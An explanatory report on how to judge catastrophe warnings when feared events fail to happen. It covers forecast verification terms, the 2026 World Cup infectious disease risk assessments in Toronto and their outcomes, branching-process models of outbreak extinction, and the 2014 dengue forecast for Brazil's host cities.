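# Calibrating catastrophe warnings when feared events usually fail to happen

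## What a warning claims and how it can be wrong

Governments, scientists and international agencies warn the public about epidemics, storms and other catastrophes, and in recent years researchers have also warned about artificial intelligence. Most of the feared events never happen, which makes the warnings hard to judge afterwards. When nothing happens, the warning may have been mistaken, it may have correctly described a small risk, or people may have heeded it and prevented the harm. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these cases comes from meteorology, where forecasters usually learn within days how a forecast turned out.

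In May 2016, 150 health experts called for the Rio de Janeiro Olympics to be moved or postponed because of Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects. The World Health Organization (WHO) rejected the call, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *World Health Organization rejects call to postpone Rio Olympics because of Zika* (2016). The Games went ahead in August. By early September, WHO had received no report of a confirmed infection among people who attended, according to its statement on the *Fourth meeting of the Emergency Committee under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016). This outcome alone does not show whether the experts were wrong, because much depends on what kind of statement they had made.

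### Forecasts, warnings, scenarios and conditional forecasts

A forecast gives the probability of an event within a stated place and time. A warning is a public message that a danger deserves action now, whatever its exact probability. A scenario describes what would happen under stated assumptions, such as no intervention. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event under a stated course of action. The table applies all four terms to one invented danger, measles at a football tournament.

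| Kind of statement | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "The chance of a measles outbreak among visitors in June or July is 10%." | A long record of such forecasts in which outbreaks came much more or less often than stated |
| Warning | "Get your measles vaccination before you travel." | Evidence, available at the time, that the danger was too small to be worth the trouble |
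| Scenario | "If nobody else gets a vaccination and one infectious visitor arrives, about 200 people will catch measles." | The assumptions held and the number of cases came out very different |
| Conditional forecast | "The chance of an outbreak is 5% if the host runs a vaccination campaign and 20% if it does not." | A poor record among hosts that took the stated course |

The *Letter to WHO Urging the Postponement or Movement of Brazil Olympics* (2016) warned about Zika without giving a probability. It called the risk to any single person low and the risk to a population high, and held that nobody could yet model the epidemic accurately. It claimed that holding the Games in Rio on schedule carried more risk of spreading the virus than holding them later or elsewhere. A count of zero confirmed cases does not contradict that comparison. In reply, *Zika is not a reason for missing the Olympic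 Games* (Codeço, Villela and colleagues, 2016) agreed that the virus was a grave concern but argued that it was not reason enough to change the plans, particularly given the time of year. The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified postponing or moving the Games, which depends on the consequences of each choice as well as on probabilities.

The line between forecasts and scenarios causes more trouble in practice. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, distinguish the two by how they treat assumptions. A forecaster's stated probability accounts for uncertainty about everything, including how people will behave. A scenario modeller chooses certain conditions, works out what would follow from them, and usually doesn't estimate how likely those conditions are. Weighting each scenario by its probability turns a set of scenarios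 into a forecast. Suppose the tournament's host has a two-thirds chance of running its vaccination campaign, and the chance of an outbreak is 5% with the campaign and 20% without it. The overall chance of an outbreak is then two thirds of 5% plus one third of 20%, which is 10%. Quoting 20% as the overall chance ignores the likelihood that the host will run the campaign.

At a workshop that *Redefining pandemic preparedness* describes, the epidemic modeller Marc Baguelin, of Imperial College London, listed several things that people often mistake for forecasts. They included projections, which hold present conditions constant, and "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, which assume, for instance, that few people follow the rules.

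### Why intervention does not refute a scenario

The best-known mix-up came during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. That September, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (2014), Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected how many cases Liberia and Sierra Leone would have by 20 January 2015 if there were no additional interventions and people did not change their behaviour. They arrived at about 550,000, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. In another scenario, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or some other safer setting by late December, and the epidemic had almost ended by 20 January. They added that the higher figures would become very unlikely as planned measures took effect. The International Business Times nevertheless put "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January" in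 the headline of *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014), although the article reported that the CDC's director did not expect the worst case to happen.

CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) records that the no-intervention scenario had given Liberia about 226,000 cases by 27 December, while the country had reported 8,012. The gap does not refute the scenario, because there had been interventions. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explains that in the intervening months health workers had built treatment units, provided home care kits and taught communities about the disease, and people had changed their behaviour. Nobody observed how many cases Liberia would have had without these changes. At one point, CDC's update mistakenly calls the 226,000 figure a "previous forecast", though it applied only if nothing was done.

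An outcome that cannot refute a scenario cannot confirm it either, and the difference between 226,000 and 8,012 does not measure how many cases the response prevented. Meltzer and colleagues had conceded from the start that people might change their contacts and burial practices on their own, and that projections of about three months might be more appropriate than longer ones.

The simplest partial check is to compare the scenario with reported cases before conditions have had time to change. Using data up to late August, the CDC model was about 9% too high for Liberia on 9 September and about 7% too low for Sierra Leone on 13 September, which is respectable. A second check is the direction of the error. Measures against Ebola should lower the count, so a no-intervention figure should be higher than the number of reported cases. But the scenario gave 7,600 cases in Sierra Leone by 27 December,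 and the country reported 9,409. Better reporting may explain part of that gap, but intervention cannot, so the model seems to have been too optimistic there.

A third check, finding the condition that fits the record afterwards, is weaker than it seems. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, used COVID-19 data from Michigan to project retrospectively four weeks ahead from 5 April 2021. The median projection was 14,200 reported cases if transmission did not change and 7,400 if it fell by a quarter. The cases actually reported fitted a fall of 45%. The researchers rightly conclude that departures from the no-change projection do not mean the model was wrong. But they arrived at the 45% in hindsight, and a modeller who can choose the condition afterwards can match many records. The comparison would be a real test if somebody had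 measured the fall in transmission separately.

Suppose a forecaster gives a high unconditional probability of a shortage of critical care beds, people stay at home in alarm, and their reaction prevents the shortage. *Performative paternalism*, a 2025 philosophy paper, discusses this effect in COVID-19 models. The outcome still counts against the forecast, because an unconditional probability should already allow for the public's reaction.

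### Counting hits and false alarms

However uncertain the danger, an agency in the end either issues a warning or does not, and the event either happens or does not. That gives four combinations. Suppose a health agency decided before each of 100 tournaments whether to warn of measles, with these results:

| | Outbreak | No outbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 6 (hits) | 18 (false alarms) | 24 |
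| No warning | 4 (misses) | 72 (correct rejections) | 76 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of outbreaks that the agency had warned of, which is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no outbreak followed, which is 18 out of 24, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of uneventful tournaments for which the agency had issued a warning, which is 18 out of 90, or 20%. A false alarm here means any warning not followed by the event, whether or not the warning was a mistake.

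The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse because their names are nearly identical, both are abbreviated FAR, and both divide the same 18 false alarms, though by different numbers. Even specialists mix them up. In *False alarms and close calls*, Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) reported that about three in four American tornado warnings in 2003 were not followed by a tornado, but they called this ratio the false alarm rate. Their *Corrigendum* (2009) corrected the error and added a survey of 26 articles in American meteorological journals, 10 of which had used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It suggested calling the ratio "probability of false alarm" and the rate "probability of false detection", although these names are not much easier to keep apart.

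The confusion misleads most when the event is rare. If the agency's hit rate stays at 60% and its false alarm rate at 20%, but there are 10 outbreaks in 1,000 tournaments instead of 100, the agency scores 6 hits and 198 false alarms. Its false alarm ratio rises from 75% to 97%, though it is no worse at telling dangerous tournaments from safe ones. A critic who knows only that 97% of its warnings were false alarms cannot tell whether the agency is careless or the disease is uncommon.

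Counting the share of correct calls does not solve this problem. In the original 100 tournaments, the agency was right 78 times, but one that never issued a warning would have been right 90 times. The *Forecast Verification Glossary* from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, notes that correct rejections dominate the table whenever events are rare. For the same reason, *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, cautions that overall accuracy can mislead.

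The table can also undervalue a useful forecast. The guide gives the example of a model that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. It would score poorly on most standard measures, although a forecaster preparing a public forecast might find it very useful. The table also records what happened but not why, so if a warning leads the host to vaccinate and the vaccinations stop an outbreak, the warning counts as a false alarm.

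### Base rates and calibration

The base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases. For the 100 tournaments it is 10%, but the figure depends on which cases count as comparable. Suppose 20 of the tournaments took place in countries where measles was already spreading, and 6 of the 10 outbreaks occurred there. The base rate for the next host in such a country is then 30%. For any other host it is 4 in 80, or 5%. The set of past cases chosen as comparable is called the reference class. *Forecast verification* describes a trade-off in making this choice for weather records: a large pool gives steadier figures but can hide real differences, while a narrow group may contain too few cases to be reliable. A new danger may have no close match. The signatories of the Zika letter lacked historical data on Zika, so they used dengue fever as a stand-in.

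Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across a collection of forecasts, so that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. *Forecast verification* says that a single probabilistic forecast is in general difficult to verify. Suppose the host runs its vaccination campaign, so the forecast chance of an outbreak is 5%, and no outbreak follows. That result had a 95% chance if the forecast was right, a 99% chance if the true probability of an outbreak was 1%, and an 80% chance if it was 20%. No outbreak was likely in all three cases, so its absence is weak evidence about which probability was right. Someone who initially thought 5% and 20% equally plausible should now put about 54% on the lower figure, up from 50%.

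An outbreak would have been more informative, leading the same person to put 80% on the higher figure. But it would not have refuted the 5% forecast, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

So the forecaster needs many comparable cases, which accumulate very slowly for some subjects. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) make this argument about elections held every four years in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. Calibration alone is also not enough. A forecaster who announced the base rate of 10% before each of the 100 tournaments would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped any host make a decision.

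In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie compares a properly constructed warning to fire insurance. Buying the policy was not a mistake just because the house never burned. This seems right, but it is hard to check whether a warning about a rare catastrophe was properly constructed. Insurers can set premiums from the records of many houses, and a buyer can ask whether the price is fair, but there are no such records for a rare catastrophe.

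### Four readings of a non-event

When a feared event fails to happen, there are four ways to read the result:

1. The danger was exaggerated. Those who warned of it put the probability or the harm higher than the evidence of the time supported.
2. The probability was low, and those who warned had stated it fairly.
3. The harm was on its way, and somebody prevented it.
4. The harm occurred, and nobody detected it.

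The first two differ in what people claimed beforehand, so it is hard to tell which applies to a warning without a number, like the Zika letter. If the public always assumes the first, people may stop responding to warnings, which is the cry-wolf effect. The third needs evidence about what would have happened otherwise, and that evidence is often thin. Successful prevention can also make the danger look as if it had never been serious, which is called the preparedness paradox. The fourth is possible for any disease with mild symptoms. GBH's *Guess How Many Zika Cases Showed Up at the Olympics* (2016) pointed out that about 80% of people who catch Zika do not know it, so there may have been infections even though no cases were confirmed.

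When a feared event does not happen, more than one explanation can be true. In its September statement, WHO's committee congratulated Brazil on its public health measures during the Games and said the lack of cases supported the committee's earlier risk assessment. The measures can have worked and the assessment can still have been right if it had already allowed for them. If it had not, the more the measures achieved, the less the lack of cases supports the assessment.

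## Outbreak risk assessments for mass gatherings and what followed

A mass gathering is an event large enough to strain its host's health planning and response. Health agencies often assess beforehand which infectious diseases might spread at one. Because the event has a fixed place and dates, anyone can later compare the assessment with what happened. The 2026 men's football World Cup, which Canada, Mexico and the United States hosted from 11 June to 19 July, is a recent test. Public Health Ontario's *Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (HIRA)* (2026) covers the six matches in Toronto. The agency, which advises Ontario's government and health services, completed its assessment on 2 September 2025, when many teams had still to qualify and nobody knew where the visitors would come from.

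### How the Toronto assessment worked

The agency's staff began with published reports of outbreaks at earlier gatherings, added local disease figures, and sorted the hazards into 15 diseases or groups of diseases. For each one they defined an "event of interest" whose likelihood they would judge. The assessment covered 28 May to 2 August 2026, which included two weeks either side of the tournament. They then agreed on levels of likelihood and impact, combined the two in a risk matrix, and noted how uncertain they were. Specialists elsewhere in the agency checked the results.

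The event of interest differed by disease. For viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, it was a single imported case, even a suspected one. For measles it was cases among the visitors, for food and waterborne disease a cluster or outbreak of stomach illness related to the tournament, and for influenza a rise above the normal level for the season. The measles rating was therefore not a forecast of an outbreak among Toronto's residents. If measles did spread locally, the agency thought short chains of transmission most likely.

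Likelihood had four levels:

| Likelihood | Meaning | Typical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Expected in most circumstances | Several incidents in the area in the last five years, regular reports from similar gatherings, or very high or rising rates of the disease |
| Likely | Likely to occur | One or two incidents in the area in the last five years, or reports from similar gatherings elsewhere |
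| Unlikely | Unlikely to occur | Incidents in the area only more than five years ago, or just one or two reports from similar gatherings elsewhere |
| Very unlikely | Only in exceptional circumstances | No reports so far, or extremely rare ones from outside mass gatherings |

These levels are rough base rates expressed in words, without percentages. The reference class is the recent history of Toronto and its neighbours, plus similar gatherings elsewhere.

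Impact meant the strain on the public health departments of Toronto and two neighbouring regions, Peel and York:

| Impact | Meaning | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Well within the departments' capacity | Mild illness that routine surveillance and laboratories can handle |
| Moderate | The departments could cope | More cases than expected or unusual clusters, manageable within existing plans for extra demand |
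| Major | The departments would be under strain | Demand beyond local plans, so that the province has to step in |
| Severe | The event would overwhelm the departments | Several areas unable to cope, with essential services at risk |

On this scale, a disease can have a major impact without making many people ill. The agency rated the impact of measles as major because it judged that even one case would mean a heavy workload for staff, who would have to trace and notify contacts, check their vaccinations, isolate some of them and offer preventive treatment to others. It rated the likelihood as "likely" because measles was increasing worldwide, imported cases had become more common in the area since 2022, and some fans might come from countries with low vaccination coverage.

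The matrix turned each pair of levels into an overall rating of low, moderate or high, which also set the priority for planning. The 15 hazards fell into it as follows:

| | Minor impact | Moderate impact | Major impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | | Moderate: food and waterborne diseases | |
| Likely | Low: sexually transmitted and blood-borne infections; other respiratory viruses | Moderate: COVID-19 | Moderate: measles |
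| Unlikely | Low: influenza; mpox | Low: legionellosis; other vaccine-preventable diseases | |
| Very unlikely | Low: diseases from insects, ticks and animals | Low: tuberculosis; drug-resistant infections; avian influenza | Low: viral haemorrhagic fevers; MERS |

Influenza and mpox had impact ratings of minor to moderate, and avian influenza had a rating of moderate to major. All three appear here under the lower of their two ratings. No hazard received a severe impact rating or a high overall rating.

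A low rating can thus describe two very different dangers. The agency thought the tournament was likely to bring a cluster of sexually transmitted infections, which clinics could easily manage. It thought an Ebola case was very unlikely, but serious enough to need national and international help. A planner who reads only the final column of ratings cannot tell these apart. For the matches in Vancouver, the *Provincial Public Health Risk Assessment* from the British Columbia Centre for Disease Control (BCCDC) has a separate section for risks of low probability and high consequence.

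The level of uncertainty described the evidence behind a rating and did not change the rating itself. Low uncertainty meant good evidence, agreement among experts and experience of similar incidents. Six of the 15 ratings had moderate uncertainty, including those for COVID-19 and measles. Ontario was in the middle of a measles epidemic when the staff made their assessment, and the published record contained no gathering held during such an epidemic.

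### Which ratings an outcome could contradict

A moderate rating meant that the event "could affect" the health departments' capacity, which is consistent with a department being strained or not. A low rating meant the event was unlikely to affect capacity, so only a strained department would count against it, and an outbreak might not strain one. If hundreds of fans had caught gonorrhoea and the clinics had treated them without trouble, the low rating would have been correct.

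The two judgments behind each rating are easier to test separately. The impact levels describe what would follow if the event happened, so they can be tested only when it does. One measles case and a record of staff hours are enough to test the claim that a single case means a heavy workload. But if no Ebola patient arrives, nobody learns whether one would have caused the expected strain.

The likelihood levels are harder to test one at a time because they are words. A summer without any cluster of stomach illness would have been surprising after a rating of "very likely", as would an Ebola case after "very unlikely". But hardly any single result would be evidence against a rating of "likely" or "unlikely".

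Taken together, however, the likelihoods implied that at least one of the events would almost certainly occur. Suppose "very likely" means 90%, "likely" 65%, "unlikely" 15% and "very unlikely" 2%. These numbers are invented, but they are reasonable readings of the words. Public Health Ontario rated one event very likely, four likely, four unlikely and six very unlikely, so about four of the 15 should have occurred. If the events were independent, the chance that none would occur was less than one in a thousand. A summer with none of them would therefore have been evidence that the agency had set its likelihoods too high, even though people would have called the tournament a success.

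Ratings from different agencies are just as hard to compare. In May 2026, the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Risk assessment* (2026) rated measles a high risk for Toronto and Vancouver, while Ontario's agency had rated it moderate. But the federal staff had asked a different question. They assessed how likely an infected international traveller, including a Canadian returning from abroad, was to enter either host region, and how much harm would follow for the traveller and the population. They rated the likelihood high and the impact on the population moderate, whereas Ontario's staff had rated the impact on health departments major. The two overall ratings therefore don't contradict each other, and no outcome could have shown one to be right and the other wrong.

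The two agencies came closer to disagreeing about mpox. Ontario's agency considered it unlikely that the tournament would bring a cluster of mpox or a case of either clade Ia or clade Ib, two variants of the virus. Eight months later, the federal agency rated the likelihood of importing clade Ib alone as moderate, citing its growing spread outside Africa. The difference may be due entirely to the newer evidence available for the later assessment.

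### Warnings before the 2026 World Cup

On 29 May, 13 days before the opening match, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, issued a measles alert. PAHO (2026) reported 20,521 confirmed cases and 25 deaths in the Americas during the first 20 weeks of the year, four times as many cases as in the same weeks of 2025. Mexico, one of the hosts, had more than half of the cases. PAHO recommended that countries advise travellers who could not show immunity to get a vaccine dose, preferably two weeks before visiting an affected area.

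This was a warning, not a forecast. Measles was already spreading in all three host countries, so the advice to get vaccinated was sound whether or not anyone with the disease entered a stadium. A tournament without an outbreak could not show that the advice was wrong.

Ebola prompted more drastic measures. Fortune (2026) reported that during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the United States asked the Congolese team to quarantine in Belgium for 21 days before travelling. The chief medical officer of a diagnostic laboratory told the magazine that measles was a much greater public health threat than Ebola. Both Canadian assessments had rated Ebola a low risk. The federal agency assessed the virus involved separately after WHO had declared the outbreak an international emergency.

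Headlines were sometimes more alarming than the experts behind them. *World Cup Creates Perfect Conditions For Infectious Diseases to Spread* (2026), from CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, states in its text that events of this scale rarely cause major outbreaks.

### What happened during the tournament

Georgetown University in Washington set up a monitoring centre in May to watch for outbreaks near the stadiums and team bases. CIDRAP's *Ad hoc organization relies on creativity, 'scrappy' funding to monitor public health* (2026) reports that when people around Seattle began to complain online of stomach trouble, the centre's 22 staff looked at wastewater data, found a large spike of adenovirus, and told the local and state health departments.

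The centre's own summary, Georgetown University's *Health Security Operations Center* (2026), lists 34 situation reports and 68 briefings. Its only disease figure is 335 further confirmed measles cases in the United States during the World Cup. This national total includes people who never went near a match, and it does not show that the tournament caused any of the cases.

The pace of new cases slowed. By PAHO's count, the United States had 1,952 cases in the first 20 weeks of the year, or about 14 a day, while 335 cases in 39 days is about 9 a day. The tournament may still have added some, because measles often declines in summer and nobody knows how far it would have declined without the fans. But a reader who saw only the dates could easily draw the wrong conclusion, because Global News' *2026 U.S. measles cases have passed record-breaking tally* (2026) reported a national total of 2,318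 within days of the final.

Officials' and journalists' statements in July were reassuring, but several came too early to show much. On 1 July, with more than two weeks of the World Cup left, Dimasin wrote that CDC's dashboard showed no measles outbreaks related to host cities (*Public health officials cross their fingers during World Cup*, 2026). *How Canada's vaccine infrastructure helped guard against infectious disease* (Gavi, 2026), written at the time of the quarter-finals and republished by the vaccine alliance Gavi, credited Canada's vigilance with "scant transmission" of measles and other contagious illness around the tournament.

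On the day of the final, CDC (2026) issued a statement about the work that had kept fans healthy. It described calls with host cities, a new data dashboard and health stations at ports of entry, but gave no number of infections or outbreaks. A measles rash appears 7 to 21 days after exposure, so a fan infected at the final would have developed it between 26 July and 9 August.

Later accounts are not much more specific. At the end of July, PAHO's *Beyond the FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reported that Mexico City's early warning system had processed 382 alerts and resolved 311 of them by the end of June. These figures measure the system's workload rather than the number of outbreaks. De St. Maurice's *Surveying for Diseases at Mass Gatherings*, a set of slides from Los Angeles County's health department, concluded that the games "went very smoothly" and named heat and air quality as the main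 health concerns. On 7 August, PAHO's *Epidemiological Alert Measles in the Americas Region* (2026) again urged countries to strengthen surveillance and vaccination.

No source reports a large outbreak that investigators traced to the World Cup. Because so many people were looking for one, this is reasonable evidence that none occurred, but weak evidence that there were no small clusters.

### Toronto's own record

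Toronto has published little to check its assessment against. The City of Toronto's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a report to the city council dated 27 July, counts about 250,000 visits to the stadium, 350,000 to the fan festival and 550 requests for medical care, but gives no figures on infections. Toronto Metropolitan University (TMU, 2026) reports that researchers sampled wastewater several times a week around the stadium, the fan festival and the training sites, but no results appear to be public. As of early December 2026, there also appears to be no public after-action report on infectious disease at the Toronto matches. The outcome is therefore unknown for food and waterborne disease, the only hazard that the agency rated very likely.

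Measles cases are the best documented. Public Health Ontario's *Measles in Ontario* (2026) lists 35 cases in the province between 1 January and 13 October, including seven in Toronto, two in Peel and one in York. The last patients in Peel and York developed a rash in April and May, before the assessment period began, and Toronto's latest case came on 21 August, after it had ended. At most six cases in the three regions therefore fell within the period, and possibly none did.

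These figures may miss foreign visitors because the province assigns each case to the place where the patient mainly lives. The agency was concerned with measles among visitors, so this is an important gap.

Travellers with measles do seem to have passed through. *Were you on these two flights or at Pearson Airport on Tuesday?* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that in July health officials in Peel warned of possible exposure on two flights and at Toronto's Pearson Airport. Gavi's article mentions another flight, from Toronto on 13 June, that led to half a dozen exposures at airports and clinics in Ontario and Québec. It is unclear from either account whether the travellers had come for the football. If one of them had, then the event the agency had rated as likely did occur. This would be compatible with "scant transmission", because the event required only a case, not further spread.

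Conditions had also changed since the assessment. Ontario's measles outbreak, with 2,377 cases, ended on 6 October 2025, about five weeks after the agency finished its ratings. The Canadian outbreak lasted until autumn 2026, three months after the final, when CP24's *Measles outbreak over after 2 years, thousands infected in Canada* (2026) reported its end. An assessor working in May 2026 would have found a better situation in Ontario than the report described, but a worse one in the Americas as a whole.

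### Cases during an event and cases caused by it

Québec hosted no World Cup matches but had 28 measles cases between late June and the quarter-finals. There is no reason to attribute these cases to the tournament without further evidence, such as a known contact at a match, a matching strain of virus, or a sound estimate of how many cases there would have been without the tournament.

The number of fans is a poor guide to the extra risk. Canada expected over a million international visitors during the World Cup, but according to Gavi's article, about 1.4 million non-residents arrive by air in a typical July, and nearly two million vehicles cross from the United States. The total during the tournament was fairly similar to an ordinary summer peak. Many of the infections that fans could have brought would have had other routes into the country.

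Closer surveillance also complicates the count. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control cautions in *Mass gathering events and communicable diseases* (2024) that it can be hard to tell whether an outbreak near a gathering would have happened anyway. Some outbreaks come to light only because health workers and journalists are paying more attention than usual. The agency's examples are a large outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in Edinburgh just before the 2012 London Olympics and a botulism outbreak in France during the 2023 Rugby World Cup, which investigators traced to a single source. Seattle's adenovirus may be another case, because in an ordinary June perhaps nobody would have connected the online complaints with the wastewater.

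Other errors make the count too low. Visitors may fall ill after they return home, where a doctor may never hear about the trip. An outbreak may also be too small to notice. According to Public Health Ontario, influenza outbreaks at open-air gatherings have typically involved 2 to 30 cases per 100,000 people attending. At that rate, the 600,000 visits to Toronto's stadium and fan festival would have produced between 12 and 180 cases, which could easily be missed among a large city's other respiratory illnesses in summer.

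### Earlier gatherings

ECDC's document is based on a rapid review of literature from January 2014 to March 2024. The reviewers found 755 records and read 34 articles in full. Given the number of gatherings and attendees, they found few reported outbreaks, with relatively few cases, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reports from the Olympic Games mentioned respiratory disease, COVID-19 and stomach infections. Only five articles covered music festivals, scout camps and similar events, but they reported outbreaks of measles, meningococcal disease, mpox and gastroenteritis.

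The finding is probably right as a broad description, but it doesn't give a base rate, because nobody counted the gatherings. Published articles are also an unrepresentative sample. Researchers may write a paper about an outbreak at a minor festival, but not about the thousands of festivals without one. On the other hand, many outbreaks go unnoticed or unpublished. The likelihood scale in the Toronto assessment also ignores the number of gatherings, since one or two earlier reports from similar gatherings justify a rating of "unlikely" whether there have been ten such gatherings or a thousand.

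Individual events show more of the variation:

| Gathering | Rating or fear beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Major events in Sydney, 2000 to 2008 | Only World Youth Day 2008, a Catholic festival, had a moderate rating | Influenza and gastroenteritis outbreaks at World Youth Day |
| Hajj, 2000 and 2001 | Infection among pilgrims in crowded conditions | Outbreaks of meningococcal disease in both years |
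| Hajj and Umrah since 2012 | MERS, a severe coronavirus disease | Some MERS cases linked to Umrah, the lesser pilgrimage, but no evidence of onward spread, according to Public Health Ontario |
| Vancouver Winter Olympics, 2010 | Influenza, after the 2009 pandemic | 82 measles cases in the province within two months, according to Gavi's article |
| London Olympics, 2012 | Imported and food-borne infections | No major outbreak at the Games; Legionnaires' disease in Edinburgh just before them, as ECDC notes |
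| Pan American Games, Toronto, 2015 | A range of infections under enhanced surveillance | 12 investigations of stomach illness or of food and water safety violations, according to Public Health Ontario |
| Euro 2020 (played in 2021) | COVID-19 | COVID-19 infections among football supporters |
| Tokyo Olympics 2020 (held in 2021) | COVID-19 | Infections among participants, and a large wave in the city whose link to the Games is hard to establish |
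| Paris Olympics, 2024 | Dengue, among other infections | No reported clusters of mosquito-borne disease, although France had dengue at the time, according to Public Health Ontario |

Sydney's record is the most encouraging for the assessors because the only event with a higher rating was the one that had outbreaks. But this is a single success, and it was unsurprising because World Youth Day took place in winter and many of the pilgrims slept close together in schools and halls. The Hajj also brings people into close contact for days. Crowds at summer football tournaments, by contrast, are mostly outdoors and tend to be healthy adults. A base rate that pools all these events would therefore understate the risk at a pilgrimage and overstate it at a football match.

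Two travellers from different parts of the world brought measles to the Vancouver Olympics, and local spread caused the rest of the 82 cases. Vancouver shows that very few infected visitors can start an outbreak, and that the disease that arrives may not be the one people feared.

Most entries in the middle column are fears or verbal ratings, which can be compared only loosely with what happened. Researchers published numerical estimates of the dengue risk at the 2014 World Cup and the Zika risk at the 2016 Olympics, both held in Brazil, and these can be tested more strictly.

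### Why most introductions die out

Infected people travel all the time, and most of them do not start an outbreak. A simple mathematical model called a branching process shows why. Each patient infects some number of others, who each infect some number in turn, and the chain either grows or dies out.

Suppose that each patient infects 1.5 others on average. The epidemic should grow, but the number infected varies a lot from patient to patient. If the numbers follow a geometric distribution, the probability that a patient infects exactly *k* people is 0.4 × 0.6^*k*. Then 40% of patients infect nobody, 24% infect one person, 14% infect two, and about 8% infect five or more. There is therefore a 40% chance that the first patient infects nobody and the chain ends immediately.

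Let *q* be the probability that a chain starting from one patient eventually dies out. If that patient infects *k* people, all *k* of their chains must die out too, which has probability *q*^*k*. Averaging over the possible values of *k* gives

*q* = 0.4 / (1 − 0.6*q*).

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, and the extinction probability of a branching process is the smaller one. So a single introduction dies out two times in three, even though the disease can spread. For this distribution, the extinction probability is one divided by the average number of new infections per case, when that average is above one.

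If each introduction has a two-thirds chance of dying out, the probability that two independent introductions both die out is 4/9, or 44%. For ten it is (2/3)^10, which is less than 2%. A host that has no outbreak after receiving one infected visitor may have been lucky, but if it has none after receiving ten, then probably either the disease spreads less easily than assumed or the host stopped the chains of transmission.

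The 2% figure depends heavily on how unevenly the infection spreads. If the average stays at 1.5 but about 65% of patients infect nobody and a few infect many (a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion parameter of 0.2), a single introduction dies out about 88% of the time, and all ten do so about 27% of the time. The introductions also may not be independent. Ten infected supporters in the same hotel share their surroundings and many of their contacts, so their chains of infection are more likely to persist or die out together.

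Vaccination can bring the average number of people each case infects below one, and every chain of infection then eventually ends. If that average is 0.6, one introduced case leads to an average of 2.5 cases, including itself. Public Health Ontario expected roughly this pattern of short measles chains in Toronto, where vaccination coverage is relatively high, though below the 95% target.

But even if each measles case infects fewer than one other person on average across a city, the average in a poorly vaccinated community can be well above one, so much depends on whom an infected visitor meets. Ontario's outbreak of 2,377 cases, its largest in decades, began in October 2024 with exposure to a travel-related case in another province, New Brunswick. According to Public Health Ontario, 89% of the people infected in the outbreak were unvaccinated.

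## Scoring outbreak forecasts: dengue in 2014 and Zika in 2016

Brazil hosted the men's football World Cup in June and July 2014 and the Summer Olympics in August 2016. Before each event, researchers published numerical estimates of the risk from a mosquito-borne virus, dengue in 2014 and Zika in 2016. These estimates are easier to score than the verbal ratings for Toronto. The dengue forecast is the better test because it gave a probability for each of the 12 host cities and for the rest of the country.

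### How the dengue forecast worked

Dengue causes fever and severe pain and is occasionally fatal. In early March 2014, three months before the opening match of the World Cup, an international team forecast how much dengue Brazil would have in June. *Evaluating probabilistic dengue risk forecasts from a prototype early warning system* (Lowe, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) later compared this forecast with the reported cases.

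The researchers fitted a statistical model to monthly dengue cases from 2000 to 2013 in Brazil's 553 microregions, which are groups of neighbouring municipalities. The model related the number of cases to the season, the temperature and rainfall of the previous three months, population density, altitude, and whether dengue had been above or below its usual level four months earlier. It also allowed for lasting differences between areas in factors the researchers had no data on, such as mosquito control.

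To forecast dengue for June 2014, the researchers used February's dengue cases and a climate forecast for March to May. Their model produced a distribution of possible dengue rates for each microregion, from which they calculated the probability of low, medium and high risk. Brazil's health ministry calls the risk low below 100 cases per 100,000 inhabitants a year, medium between 100 and 300, and high above 300. Because these thresholds are annual rates, the risk in a single month is high above 25 cases per 100,000 people.

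The researchers then turned the three probabilities into one warning level. The level was low if the probability of low risk was above 68%. Otherwise, it was high if the probability of high risk was above 18%, and medium if not. They had chosen these cut-offs by checking which ones best separated the risk categories in 2000–2013. A high warning could therefore be issued even when high risk was unlikely, but such a low threshold can be right when precautions do little harm compared with an outbreak.

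### The 12 host cities

| Area | Probability of low, medium, high | Warning level | Actual rate, June 2014 | Actual category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natal | 32%, 20%, 48% | High | 780 | High |
| Fortaleza | 34%, 20%, 46% | High | 507 | High |
| Recife | 57%, 24%, 19% | High | 161 | Medium |
| Salvador | 56%, 27%, 17% | Medium | 149 | Medium |
| Rio de Janeiro | 62%, 25%, 13% | Medium | 32 | Low |
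| Manaus | 63%, 25%, 12% | Medium | 110 | Medium |
| Belo Horizonte | 65%, 24%, 11% | Medium | 126 | Medium |
| Brasília | 73%, 20%, 7% | Low | 725 | High |
| Cuiabá | 71%, 22%, 7% | Low | 168 | Medium |
| São Paulo | 99%, 1%, 0% | Low | 161 | Medium |
| Curitiba | 100%, 0%, 0% | Low | 4 | Low |
| Porto Alegre | 100%, 0%, 0% | Low | 1 | Low |

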